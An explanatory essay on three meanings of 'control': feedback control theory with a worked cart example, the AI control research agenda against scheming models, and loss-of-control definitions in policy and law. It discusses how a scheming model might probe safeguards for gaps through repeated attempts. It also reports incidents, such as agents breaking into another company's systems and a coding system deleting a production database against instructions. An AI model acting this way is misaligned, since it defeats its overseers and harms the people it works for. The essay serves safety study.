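# What "control" means in control theory, AI control research and loss-of-control policy

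## Three uses of one word, and the engineering ideas behind the oldest

The sentence "The laboratory kept its AI system under control throughout the trial" can mean three things today. A control engineer would take it to mean that a device measured what the system was doing, compared the measurement with a target and corrected the difference. A researcher in AI control, a young branch of AI safety, would take it to mean that the laboratory's safeguards would have prevented serious harm even if the model had been working against the people who ran it. A policymaker worried about "loss of control" would understand that humans could still direct the system, hold it within limits and stop it.

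A trial can show control in all three senses or in only one. For example, a model may stay exactly on its performance target for a week, which satisfies the engineer, even though no safeguard would have stopped it if it had pursued a different goal.

| Use | Object of control | Who or what exercises it | What it has to withstand | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback control (engineering) | A machine or process, the "plant" | A controller, usually automatic | Disturbances, such as wind or a slope, that push without aiming to defeat the controller | The output stays near its target |
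| AI control (research agenda) | What an AI model can bring about | The developer, through measures outside the model | Attempts by the model itself to subvert those measures | No serious harm, even if the model's goals differ from those its developers intend |
| Loss of control (policy; the row describes its absence) | AI systems in use | Developers, operators, governments | Systems slipping out of human direction; definitions differ on how severe and how permanent the slip must be | Humans can reliably direct, constrain and stop the systems |

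*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the writing on AI loss of control and finds that even authors who discuss it at length do not first establish what control is. The paper also collects definitions from other fields. In military writing, control means a commander's authority over subordinate units, and in management writing it means the ways in which managers get their staff to carry out a strategy. The engineering definition, which the paper quotes from a textbook by Doyle and colleagues, is much narrower: the aim is to make some output behave in a desired way by manipulating some input. Chin and colleagues consider this definition too rigid for questions about society, but it comes with theorems, and anyone who wants to apply those theorems to AI has to understand them.

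### The feedback loop

*Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020), a lecture from Lund University, illustrates the parts of a control system with a car's cruise control. The car is the plant, the system the controller acts on. Its input is the throttle and its output is the speed. The target, also called the reference, is the speed the driver has chosen, and the main disturbance is the slope of the road.

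In the loop, a sensor measures the car's speed. The controller subtracts this measurement from the target speed to get the error, then uses the error to compute a throttle setting. An actuator moves the throttle, the car responds, and the sensor measures again. When the car meets a hill, it slows down, the error grows, the throttle opens and the speed recovers. Because the controller responds to the error, it doesn't need to detect the hill, and it also compensates for a headwind or a heavy trailer that its designer never considered.

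The alternative is open-loop control, which in Bernhardsson's phrase means to "make a plan and execute it". An open-loop cruise control would fix the throttle at the setting that gives 100 kilometres an hour on a flat road, and the car would not hold that speed on a hill. In a textbook chapter from Pearson, a controller is closed-loop if it uses a measurement of the output to compute what to do, and open-loop if it does not. The chapter also distinguishes regulators, which hold an output steady against unknown disturbances, from servo systems, which follow a moving target. Cruise control is a regulator, and so is the cart described below.

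FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a textbook on feedback systems, lists three drawbacks of feedback: a badly designed loop can make a stable system unstable, feedback lets sensor noise affect the system's behaviour, and it makes the whole more complicated by tying its parts together. Feedback also acts only once an error has appeared, so it suits plants in which a small error does little damage.

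### From governors to Kalman

The first widely used feedback controllers were mechanical. James Watt's steam engines had a pair of balls that swung outward as the engine sped up, closing the steam valve. According to the Clerk Maxwell Foundation, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin refined such designs, and his work led the physicist James Clerk Maxwell to model them mathematically. In *On Governors* (1868), Maxwell defined a governor as the part of a machine that keeps its speed nearly uniform. He needed Jenkin's governor to steady a spinning coil in the experiments that fixed the value of the ohm, according to the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*, which also describes Maxwell's paper as the foundation of cybernetics.

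The word "cybernetics" came much later, from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 described control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour toward a goal. He took it from the Greek for "steersman", which is also the source of "governor", through Latin. Wiener's idea also covered animals and organisations, and Chin and colleagues trace the military and managerial senses of control partly to him.

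The exact definitions of observability and controllability come from the Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), he wanted to find laws of control that hold for any device, as Claude Shannon had for communication. He asked how much information a given kind of control requires, and which properties of a plant limit control no matter who designs the controller. Observability and controllability answer the second question. They are properties of the plant together with its sensors and actuators, so a better controller cannot supply them if they are missing.

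### A model, and a cart

The central idea is the state, which Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes as the least information about a system's past needed to predict the effect of that past on the future. For a cart on a straight, frictionless track, the state is two numbers, position and speed. Once these are known, the cart's position ten minutes ago doesn't help predict where it will go.

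Write x(t) for the list of state variables at step t, u(t) for the input and y(t) for what the sensors report. The standard linear model in discrete time is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next without any input, B describes how the input affects the state, and C describes which parts of the state the sensors measure. "Linear" means that effects add up and scale, so doubling an input doubles its effect, whatever state the system is in.

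Let p be the cart's distance from the place where it should stand, and v its speed in units per step. The input u is a push that changes the speed. Then

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

With the state written as (p, v), the rows of A are [1 1] and [0 1], and B is the column (0, 1). A push changes the speed at once and the position only one step later. Engineers call the continuous version of this cart the double integrator. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* (2024), a robotics paper, uses it as a test case and calls it a fundamental problem in control theory.

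### Observability

A system is observable if someone who knows the model can work out its state from a record of the inputs and outputs over a finite time. The test is to stack the matrices C, CA, CA², up to CAⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of state variables, and check that the stack has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent.

The case with zero inputs shows why the test works. The first reading is Cx(0), the next is CAx(0), and the one after that is CA²x(0). Each reading gives an equation for the same unknown starting state, and n independent equations determine its n unknowns. Kalman also showed that once a reading adds no independent equation, no later reading will.

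Suppose the cart has a position sensor, so that C is [1 0]. Then CA is [1 1], the two rows are independent, the rank is 2, and the cart is observable. Two position readings are therefore enough to work out its speed. If the sensor shows 8 and then 6, the cart was moving at −2. If someone pushed it between the readings, its speed is now −2 plus the push, so the inputs have to be known.

If a speedometer replaces the position sensor, C becomes [0 1] and CA is also [0 1]. The second reading repeats the first, so the rank is 1 and the position cannot be determined. Two carts that start at the same speed, one at position 8 and the other at 800, will always show the same speedometer readings if they are given the same pushes. The speed record shows how far each cart has travelled since the recording began, but not where it started, so an observer cannot tell how far the cart is from its target.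 In general, as Gilbert (1963), who developed the theory alongside Kalman, put it, an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that no measurement of its available outputs can reveal.

Kalman gave a method for estimating the state of an observable plant, and engineers still use many variants of it. An observer runs a model of the plant alongside the real one, with the same inputs, and uses the difference between the predicted and real outputs to correct the model's state. This makes the observer itself a feedback loop, which controls an estimate instead of a machine. With exact measurements, the model's state matches the plant's after at most n readings.

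### Controllability

Controllability is the corresponding property for inputs. A system is controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs takes it from one to the other in finite time. The test places the columns B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side in a matrix, which must again have rank n. The last input moves the state along B. The effect of the input before it is multiplied by A over one more step, so that input moves the final state along AB. If these directions together span the state space, some combination of inputs reaches any point in it.

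For the cart, B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. Two pushes are enough to bring it to rest at 0. If it starts at rest at position 8, a push of −8 gives it a velocity of −8, and a push of +8 one step later stops it as it reaches 0. Kalman proved that any controllable plant with n state variables can reach zero in at most n steps. He pointed out that he had not assumed feedback. Feedback followed from requiring every starting state to reach zero in the shortest possible time, because the only rule that did so computed each push from the current state.

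The definition guarantees that a system can reach a state, but not that it can stay there. The cart can reach position 3 at speed 5, but one step later it will be at position 8. The definition also sets no limit on the size of the push. Kalman briefly considered limited inputs and found that they matter most when parts of a plant grow on their own. With limited inputs, those parts can return to zero only from within a bounded region, while parts that merely persist, like the cart's position, can return from anywhere given enough time. Some writers on AI use "controllability" to mean whether a deployed system yields when someone tells it to stop or change course. That is a different property, better called "runtime authority", and it has no rank test.

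In Kalman's example of a plant that fails the test, one input drives two identical systems in parallel, and the sensor reports the sum of their outputs. The input can steer that sum but has no effect on a second combination of the two states. The failure is hard to notice because the terms describing this second combination cancel in the usual formula relating input to output, which then looks like the formula for a single well-behaved system. Two identical carts that always receive the same push are uncontrollable in the same way. If they start at rest three units apart, no sequence of pushes will close the gap. In the 1963 paper, Kalman generalised the point by showing that records of inputs and outputs determine only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable. Two systems can therefore differ in everything else and still produce the same records.

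A plant is controllable exactly when a certain "dual" plant is observable, but one plant can have either property without the other. The cart with only a speedometer is controllable but not observable. Some pair of pushes would bring it to its target, but the operator can't determine which pair.

### Stability

In the linear model, the eigenvalues of A determine whether the system, left alone, comes back after a push. An eigenvalue is a factor by which one step multiplies a particular combination of the state variables. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, every combination shrinks and the state returns to zero. Eigenvalues can be complex numbers, so engineers state the condition geometrically: all eigenvalues must lie inside the unit circle. If any lies outside, some deviations grow without limit.

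Both eigenvalues of the unassisted cart equal 1, so they lie on the unit circle, not inside it. A cart at rest stays where it is, but nothing brings a moving cart back, so one nudged to a speed of 0.1 units per step will be 10 units away after a hundred steps.

Feedback can change this. If the controller sets u = −Kx, where K is a row of numbers called gains, the combined system evolves by A − BK in place of A, and the designer picks K to put the eigenvalues where they should be. *Observability* (2016), a set of lecture slides on state-space design, notes the condition: the controllability matrix must have full rank. For the cart, take

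u = −0.25p − v

The new speed is then v − 0.25p − v, or simply −0.25p. The rows of the combined matrix are [1 1] and [−0.25 0], its eigenvalues solve λ² − λ + 0.25 = 0, and since the left side is (λ − 0.5)², both of them are 0.5. Starting at rest from p = 8, the cart does this:

| Step | Position p | Speed v | Push u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
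| 4 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −0.625 | 0.25 |

The first push starts the cart, and the controller brakes from step 2 onward. The eigenvalue shows up in the table as the halving of p + 2v at every step, from 8 to 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. By step 10 the cart is less than 0.1 from its target. The two-push plan reached the target in two steps, but it needed pushes of size 8, while this rule never needs more than 2.

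Without the speed term, the rule becomes u = −0.25p, which still always pushes the cart toward the target. But the eigenvalues become 1 ± 0.5i, with magnitude about 1.12, so the swings grow. The cart that began 8 units to one side overshoots the target and gets more than 17 units away on the other side before it turns. This is the simplest form of the first drawback on FBSwiki's list, in which a correction in the right direction makes matters worse. The example also shows why observability matters to a controller, since a position sensor is enough only because the controller can compute the speed from successive readings.

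A controller with only a speedometer does worse. Its natural rule is u = −v, which cancels any movement. Each bump sets the cart rolling for one step before the rule stops it. The speedometer then returns to zero, but the cart stays displaced. After many bumps the cart may be anywhere, even though the speedometer readings suggested that the controller was working.

A slight slope in the track, which adds 0.5 to the speed at every step, shows the difference between open and closed loop. The open-loop plan of −8 and then +8, worked out for a level track, leaves the cart at 0.5 and moving at speed 1. With no further correction, the slope keeps accelerating the cart, which is 22.5 units away by step 10. Under the feedback rule, the cart settles at position 2, where the rule's push exactly balances the slope. This fits FBSwiki's working definition of a stable loop, in which bounded disturbances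 give bounded errors. The remaining error of 2 is usual for a correction proportional to the error. Engineers remove it with an integral term, which adds up past errors and pushes harder for as long as any error remains.

### What these results assume

Every result above starts from known matrices. Kalman called his assumptions of a linear plant with finitely many state variables "very restrictive but standard", and wrote in 1960 that only fragments of a comparable theory existed for nonlinear or random systems. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* shows the value of a known model by comparing two methods on the double integrator. The linear quadratic regulator, a classical method, computes the best controller directly from the equations. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, improves by trial and error without using them. PPO did not reach the same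 performance, even with 1,024 simulated copies to practise on and considerably more training. This is one toy problem, and it is weak evidence about plants whose equations nobody can write down, which are the ones that lead people to use learning.

The model need not be perfect, though. Feedback tolerates errors in the size of an effect far better than an error in its direction. If the cart's motor is half or twice as strong as the designer believed, the cart still comes to rest at the target under u = −0.25p − v. The same is true for any motor up to about 2.3 times the assumed strength. But if the motor is wired backwards, the cart runs away from the target.

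A second assumption is that the target is a number on the same scale as the measurement, so the controller can find the error by subtraction. For convenience, Kalman set the desired state to zero at all times. The loop relies on the sensor to correct the plant and has no way to correct the sensor itself. If the position sensor reads 3 units too high, the controller brings the cart to rest at −3 while the display shows an error of zero. The loop also cannot compute an error for a target that nobody has a way to measure, such as "does no serious harm".

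The last assumption is that nobody watches the controller and times disturbances in response. Kalman treats noise as random, with an average of zero and each value independent of earlier ones. Slopes and headwinds are more regular than that, but they aren't timed in response to the controller either.

The theory can still work against an adversary. Suppose an adversary knows the control rule perfectly and can change the cart's speed by at most 0.5 at each step. Once the effect of the starting position has faded, the worst the adversary can do is hold the cart 2 units from its target, exactly as the slope did, because a steady push in one direction is the most damaging choice against this rule. Bounds of this kind hold for every disturbance up to a given size, whether or not it is planned.

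The bound depends on the adversary having only that one way to affect the system. Someone who can alter the sensor's readings, reverse the motor or change how the cart responds to a push can change A, B or C, which the calculation took as fixed. Engineers can normally treat them as fixed because a cart does not adjust its own dynamics in response to the controller, but in AI control the plant itself is the possible adversary.

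## AI control: safety that does not depend on the model's good intentions

Nobody has a reliable test for whether a powerful AI model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A model that behaves well in every trial may have the right goals, or it may behave well because it has recognised the trials. The trial results would look the same either way.

Researchers in AI control therefore ask whether a deployment would still be safe if the model were trying to cause harm. *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (Filan, 2024), an interview with two founders of the agenda, describes the aim as ensuring that AI systems "couldn't take over the world, even if they were trying to".

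The founding essay of AI control is Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, from January 2024. It focuses mainly on the risk from a "scheming" model, one that hides its misalignment and works against its overseers to gain power. A developer can prevent a catastrophe from such a model either through alignment, which means making sure that the model isn't scheming, or through control, which means making sure that a scheming model would fail because it can't defeat the safeguards around it. A developer who works on both suffers a catastrophe from scheming only if both fail. For example, if alignment fails one time in five, and the safeguards then fail one time in ten, the chance of catastrophe is 2%.

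A model that could do enormous damage but doesn't aim to is aligned without being controlled. A model can also be controlled without being aligned, like a disloyal employee at a company with good security. Redwood Research relies heavily on this comparison. Companies that are serious about security limit what a few disloyal employees can do rather than try to prove that every employee is loyal, which would be too hard.

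The case for control rests largely on what developers can measure. Redwood Research's *AI Control*, a short summary of the agenda, notes that evaluators can test a model's capability to subvert safeguards instead of its propensity to do so. Developers can therefore plan for a hostile model without believing that it has intentions. This partly answers Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge whose view The Indian Express reported in September 2026. He argues that words such as "scheming" and "rogue" can imply intentions that a system's behaviour doesn't establish.

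### An old name with a new meaning

In older texts, "AI control" means roughly what "alignment" means now. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "the control problem" to mean the problem of coping with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's. The phrase covered both giving the AI the right preferences and confining it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "AI control" as the title of a blog on the design of "safe, efficient AI systems" (*Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, 2016), a much broader subject than safeguards against a hostile model. A forum discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces how the name changed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in November 2014, and other researchers shortened the phrase. In 2016 Christiano still preferred "AI control" for the problem of ensuring that AI systems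 "don't competently pursue the wrong thing", but by 2018 he had renamed the blog *AI Alignment*. In 2018 a newsletter and a research forum also adopted "alignment" in their names, and the term became popular.

Alignment in Christiano's later sense concerns what a system is trying to do, so it leaves out confinement, which is one half of Bostrom's control problem. "AI control" has meant something close to confinement since December 2023, when Redwood's researchers published a paper testing whether safeguards would hold against a model that tried to subvert them. An "AI control" proposal from 2016 may therefore be a plan for giving a model good goals, while one from 2024 is a plan for staying safe if that has failed.

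### What the argument assumes

AI control uses the same reasoning as a security team, which lists the plausible attackers and then argues that even an attacker using the best available strategy would probably fail. Here the attacker is the developer's own model, so the developer must first decide which models to suspect.

Good behaviour can't show that a capable model isn't scheming, so Redwood Research currently knows only one way to rule out scheming with confidence, which is to show that a model is too weak to do it. The essay put GPT-4 in this class. Models judged too weak to scheme make up the trusted workforce, together with human staff, and every stronger model counts as untrusted. A "red team", people who play the attacker, then looks for ways an untrusted model could cause an unacceptable outcome, and the developer estimates how often these attacks would succeed.

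This estimate is cautious only if the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as the model is. Redwood Research thinks that is achievable for the first very useful models, because the red team has months to think and can learn from failed attempts, while a model that fails may get caught. The evaluators must also measure the model's abilities accurately even if it tries to hide them. According to the essay, neither is likely to go perfectly, and if an evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the real figure is probably more like 5% to 20%. That is a large correction for the agenda's own founders to make, though it is a judgement with no data behind it.

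Developers also have to weigh safety against usefulness. A developer who never ran the model would have perfect control but no benefit, so a safeguard's value depends on both how much risk it removes and how much useful work it prevents. The useful work Redwood Research has in mind is mostly research that makes later AI systems safer. Redwood calls a model "transformatively useful" if it could substantially reduce the risk from its successors, and expects such models to arrive before models that no practical safeguard can contain. The control agenda is meant for the period between those two arrivals.

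The essay estimates that a company building more powerful models as fast as it can might pass through that period in less than a year. The hope is that the leading companies will be one to three years ahead of the rest and will use that lead to wait before building more powerful models.

Redwood Research also argues that waiting to use more capable models delays research less than it seems. Suppose that researchers without AI help would need 30 years to make all earlier work obsolete, and that setting up safeguards takes 3 months whichever model they use. With a model that speeds up research 30 times, they would finish in 1 year and 3 months. With one that speeds it up 3,000 times, they would finish in 3 months and a few days. The second model is a hundred times faster but saves only about a year, and it may be far more dangerous.

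The founders of AI control acknowledge that it works only up to some level of model capability. As the gap between the trusted workforce and the strongest models widens, the workforce can no longer check what those models produce, and the red team can no longer stand in for them. Superhuman skill at hacking or persuasion would be especially damaging to control. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, writes in its textbook that control may work for systems in the human range of ability, even if superintelligence requires alignment.

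It remains unclear how near the ceiling is. The essay admits that its optimism about systems below that level is hard to justify briefly and comes mostly from thinking through many cases. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that oversight matters more because alignment remains unsolved, but the institute's own tests indicate that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Control may well become harder to achieve as the need for it grows.

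The agenda also depends on companies carrying out their control plans carefully, because even a sound plan offers little protection otherwise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who had been sceptical that AI would escape human control, wrote in 2026 that preventing this requires both better alignment and stronger external safeguards. According to The Indian Express, they also acknowledged that companies had not implemented basic controls as well as the two researchers had expected.

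### A disturbance does not choose

The main difference between AI control and ordinary feedback control, and one that changes what counts as a good safeguard, is that an AI model may work against its safeguards. A car's cruise control may handle hills badly, but that isn't why there are hills on the road. An AI model trying to defeat its safeguards would look for the cases they handle badly.

Suppose a system can have 100 kinds of fault, and there are two automatic checks for them. Check A always catches 99 kinds and always misses the other one, while Check B misses each kind one time in ten.

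| | Share of random faults stopped, all kinds equally likely | Share stopped if an opponent knows the check and picks the kind |
|---|---|---|
| Check A | 99% | 0% |
| Check B | 90% | 90% |

An engineer dealing with random faults should choose check A, because its average miss rate is 1%, compared with 10% for check B. The highest miss rate matters more to a developer who fears an opponent, and that rate is 100% for A but still 10% for B, so this developer should choose B. Someone who tested the checks only on randomly drawn faults would choose A in both cases.

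The 0% figure applies only if the opponent knows where the gap is. An opponent that has to guess, and gets one attempt, beats check A only 1% of the time. But if failed attempts have no consequences, it can try one kind after another and will find the gap after about 50 attempts on average. Check B is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. By the seventh, the opponent is more likely than not to have got through.

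Redwood Research counts catching a model in a failed attempt as a success, because the developer would then know that the model was misaligned and would be far more likely to shut it down. The essay contrasts this with Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, whose attackers can come back from a new internet address each time the company blocks them.

Past experience is also weaker evidence of safety when there is an opponent. A thousand uneventful drives are good evidence that a cruise control can handle the roads it will meet, because roads do not act strategically. The same record for an AI model is equally consistent with the model being harmless and with it not yet having had a good opportunity to cause harm.

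### Control theory's own worst cases

It would be wrong to conclude that engineers plan only for accidents. From the late 1970s they developed robust control, the study of controllers that keep working for every disturbance and every modelling error within stated limits. Game-theoretic control treats the disturbance as a player who wants the controller to fail. The designer looks for the rule whose worst outcome is least bad:

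minimise over K the maximum, over all w in W, of J(K, w)

Here K is the control rule, w is a sequence of disturbances, W is the set of sequences the opponent can produce, and J is the damage, for example the greatest distance from the target.

The cart from the previous section illustrates this. Under its rule, u = −0.25p − v, an opponent who could change the cart's speed by up to 0.5 per step could hold it 2 units from its target. The rule u = −p − 2v keeps the cart closer. Substituting it into the cart's equations gives p(t+2) = w(t), so the cart's position equals the speed change the opponent made two steps earlier. Once the effect of the starting position has gone, the cart is never more than 0.5 units from its target.

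The new rule has two drawbacks. It pushes harder, starting with a push of 8 from rest at position 8, where the old rule used 2. It also tolerates less error in the model. The old rule works with a motor up to about 2.3 times as strong as the designer believed, while the new one fails above 1.33 times. The new rule is therefore preferable when the designer is more worried about an opponent than about errors in the model. Robust control can calculate a compromise, provided that someone first states how hard the opponent can push and how wrong the model can be.

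So these methods need a bounded set of disturbances and a model of how each disturbance affects the plant. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, calls for more use of such methods in AI safety and suggests game-theoretic control as a way to analyse deception. Perrier also complains that tests of AI safety protocols provide evidence under specific conditions but no proof that extends beyond them.

AI control has something like a bounded set, because a developer can restrict what a model is connected to, and a model can't directly change a system it has no access to. But the set of remaining actions is still vast, and there is no useful way to measure the size of an action. Halving a push on the cart halves its effect, whereas changing one character of a program may do nothing or may ruin it. The model's capability is therefore the more important limit, because it determines which of the permitted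 actions the model could find and carry out. Developers have to estimate that limit by experiment for each new model.

AI control has no model of the plant, partly by choice. Redwood Research wants evaluations to treat the AI almost as a black box, because evidence from its internal structure could rest on false assumptions about how scheming models work. It is easier to become confident that a model can't do something than to predict how it will behave. Without a plant model, however, researchers have no equations from which to derive a guarantee.

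The calculation for the cart covers every push in W, so 2 units is an upper limit on the damage. AI control researchers also want to know the worst case, as in game-theoretic control, but so far they have to search for it instead of calculating it. A red team can report only the worst attack it found, and a more damaging one may exist. Even if the team measures that attack perfectly, the result is a lower limit on the worst case, and a safety guarantee needs an upper limit. The founders' increase from 1% to between 5% and 20% is partly an allowance for attacks that nobody found.

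### Objections and replies

Wentworth (2025), the agenda's best-known critic, doesn't dispute that its safeguards could work. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that early powerful systems scheme successfully. He thinks that most of the danger comes later, from superintelligence, and that the main job of early systems is to help align their successors.

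In the failure he considers typical, a company asks an early system for a way to align superintelligence and receives what he calls "slop", research that looks fine but is wrong. The researchers can't test the method safely, because that would mean building the superintelligence. They believe the answer and go ahead. The early system may have had no hostile aim, in which case a monitor watching for sabotage would have nothing to flag.

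A hypothetical example shows why this matters for priorities. Suppose that early systems carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and later ones 80%. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Halving the early risk raises it to 19%, while cutting the later risk from 80% to 70% raises it to 27%. But this comparison treats the two risks as separate, whereas control researchers hope that honest work from early systems will reduce the later risk. It also ignores the effort each improvement takes, and cutting the later risk may be much harder.

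Buck Shlegeris of Redwood commented that Wentworth's essay was a reasonable account of the limits of AI control but a poor argument for giving it less than, say, 20% of safety research. He thought it was clearly good to stop early systems from escaping or sabotaging research. He counted getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of the agenda, and said that AI control had never been presented as a complete plan. But he also said that getting useful research out of a model that isn't scheming is not an AI control problem, which puts the failure Wentworth considers typical outside the agenda.

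About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had identified their disagreement but had not argued it out. He expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. How much effort control deserves depends on which of them is right about this. Wentworth's point about slop stands, and Shlegeris hardly contests it.

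The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a more general objection in *AI Safety*. They assume that AI systems will inevitably fail, that more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. On these assumptions, safety measures do more harm than good in expectation. AI control seems vulnerable to this objection because its purpose is to let developers use models that they would otherwise have to leave unused. Its founders would deny that failure is inevitable during the period they care about. They hope to use that period to make later systems safer, and to delay building systems they can't control. If developers build those systems anyway, the objection regains much of its force.

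Kulveit (2025), in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, worries that control would prevent failures that could serve as useful warnings. He argues that society's own defences against a takeover would stop most of the misaligned systems that control would stop, and that the public would be alarmed in the process. He expects that a company that used control to stop a dangerous model would announce only that its safety systems had performed as designed. He compares control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the flood that comes every 50 years. People build houses by the river because it seems safe, so the great flood does more damage than it would have done without the dam.

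In a comment on Kulveit's essay, a defender of control argued that people are more likely to get evidence of misalignment if they look for it. Apart from escape, the commenter said, most of the dangerous things a model could do, such as sabotaging the company's research, would happen inside the company and might never be discovered unless they were caught there. Kulveit replied that it matters who holds the evidence. He noted that in aviation, governments acted on known problems only after people had died.

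The events of 2026 give some support to each side. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, three heads of AI companies called for slower development, The Indian Express reported. This public response followed a failure of containment, much as Kulveit would predict. But OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and announced a system for reporting such incidents, which is more openness than he expected from a company in its position.

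## Loss of control in policy and law

AI control is a developer's plan for its own models. Governments worry more broadly that an AI system, whoever built it, might one day act in ways that nobody can correct. In 2025 the phrase "loss of control" entered a California statute, a European code of practice and a bill in the US Senate. Its meaning there affects what companies must assess before they release a model and what they must report afterwards.

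Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found no consensus. They fear that officials will raise the alarm over minor events or miss the early signs of a serious one.

Six texts show how far definitions of loss of control differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a research agenda. The EU Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53, the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), became law in September 2025. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control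 scenarios are. The research organisation RAND defined the term in a 2025 report on emergency preparedness. Stix and colleagues quote the bill's definition and RAND's.

| Text | What counts as loss of control | Must it be hard to reverse? | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | Yes, regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible" | Not stated |
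| Singapore Consensus | AI systems operate outside human control | Yes, there must be "no clear path to regaining control" | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice | Humans lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No | Not in the definition |
| SB 53 | No definition | No | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of seven behaviours, such as subverting shutdown | No | Clearly only for the seventh |
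| RAND | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI | No | Consequences must be unintended and "potentially catastrophic" |

### Where the definitions part

The definitions differ most on whether a loss of control must be impossible to reverse. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which the Singapore Consensus still uses. Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether a loss counts if recovery is possible but very difficult and expensive. The 2026 edition counts such cases. The older wording is also weak because whether a path is clear depends on what people know at the time. An event could be a loss of control while nobody knows how to stop the system, and no longer look like one once somebody does.

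The EU Code doesn't require a loss of control to be irreversible. It lists difficulty of reversal among six "contributing characteristics" of systemic risks, none of them essential. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This event fits the Code's wording because the user couldn't reliably direct the system, but it doesn't fit the Safety Report's because regaining control was simple.

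*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's narrow definition because catastrophic events need a different kind of response from merely worrying ones. That makes sense for emergency planning, but the paper also assumes that the definition covers only catastrophic events, which isn't quite true. For example, a program that had copied itself onto millions of computers might be extremely expensive to remove and still do little damage.

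RAND's definition refers to oversight, while most of the others refer to control. Either can fail without the other. If nobody is watching a system but anyone could switch it off, oversight has failed but control hasn't. Engineers who can see exactly what a system is doing but can't stop it have oversight without control.

The texts also differ on whose control matters. The Code's test is whether humans can direct, modify or shut down "a model", so it applies to one model at a time. The Safety Report covers one or more systems, and its phrase "anyone's control" excludes theft, because a stolen model that obeys the thief is still under someone's control. SB 53 refers at one point to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which is a much easier condition to meet than escaping everyone's control.

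Definitions of loss of control differ on how capable the AI must be. Stix and colleagues found that some researchers reserve the term for systems more intelligent than humans, or for superintelligence. Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A definition that requires superintelligence excludes every incident so far, however serious. The legal texts mostly set a minimum capability through their scope. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU threshold within a few years.

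Harm matters most in California, where SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, whether or not anyone is injured. The law never defines "loss of control". The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but it has no such duty for loss of control.

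*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which applies a method of accident analysis to AI, describes two views of losing control. Some researchers consider it a psychological harm in itself, whatever follows. The more common view is that it is a hazard, a state that may lead to harm. The hazard view seems more useful for a reporting law, because a regulator that hears only about injuries learns nothing from cases where luck prevented one.

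By contrast, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines a loss-of-control scenario most broadly. Its definition includes any AI system that operates "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that covers a bank's chatbot that a customer has persuaded to write a poem. The last item on the list is a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". A court might take "otherwise" to mean that the earlier items also require harm to humanity, which would make the definition very narrow. The wording allows either reading, and the choice would matter if the bill passed, because the text on the U.S. Congress site lists a loss-of-control scenario first among "adverse AI incidents".

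### Active, passive, sudden and gradual

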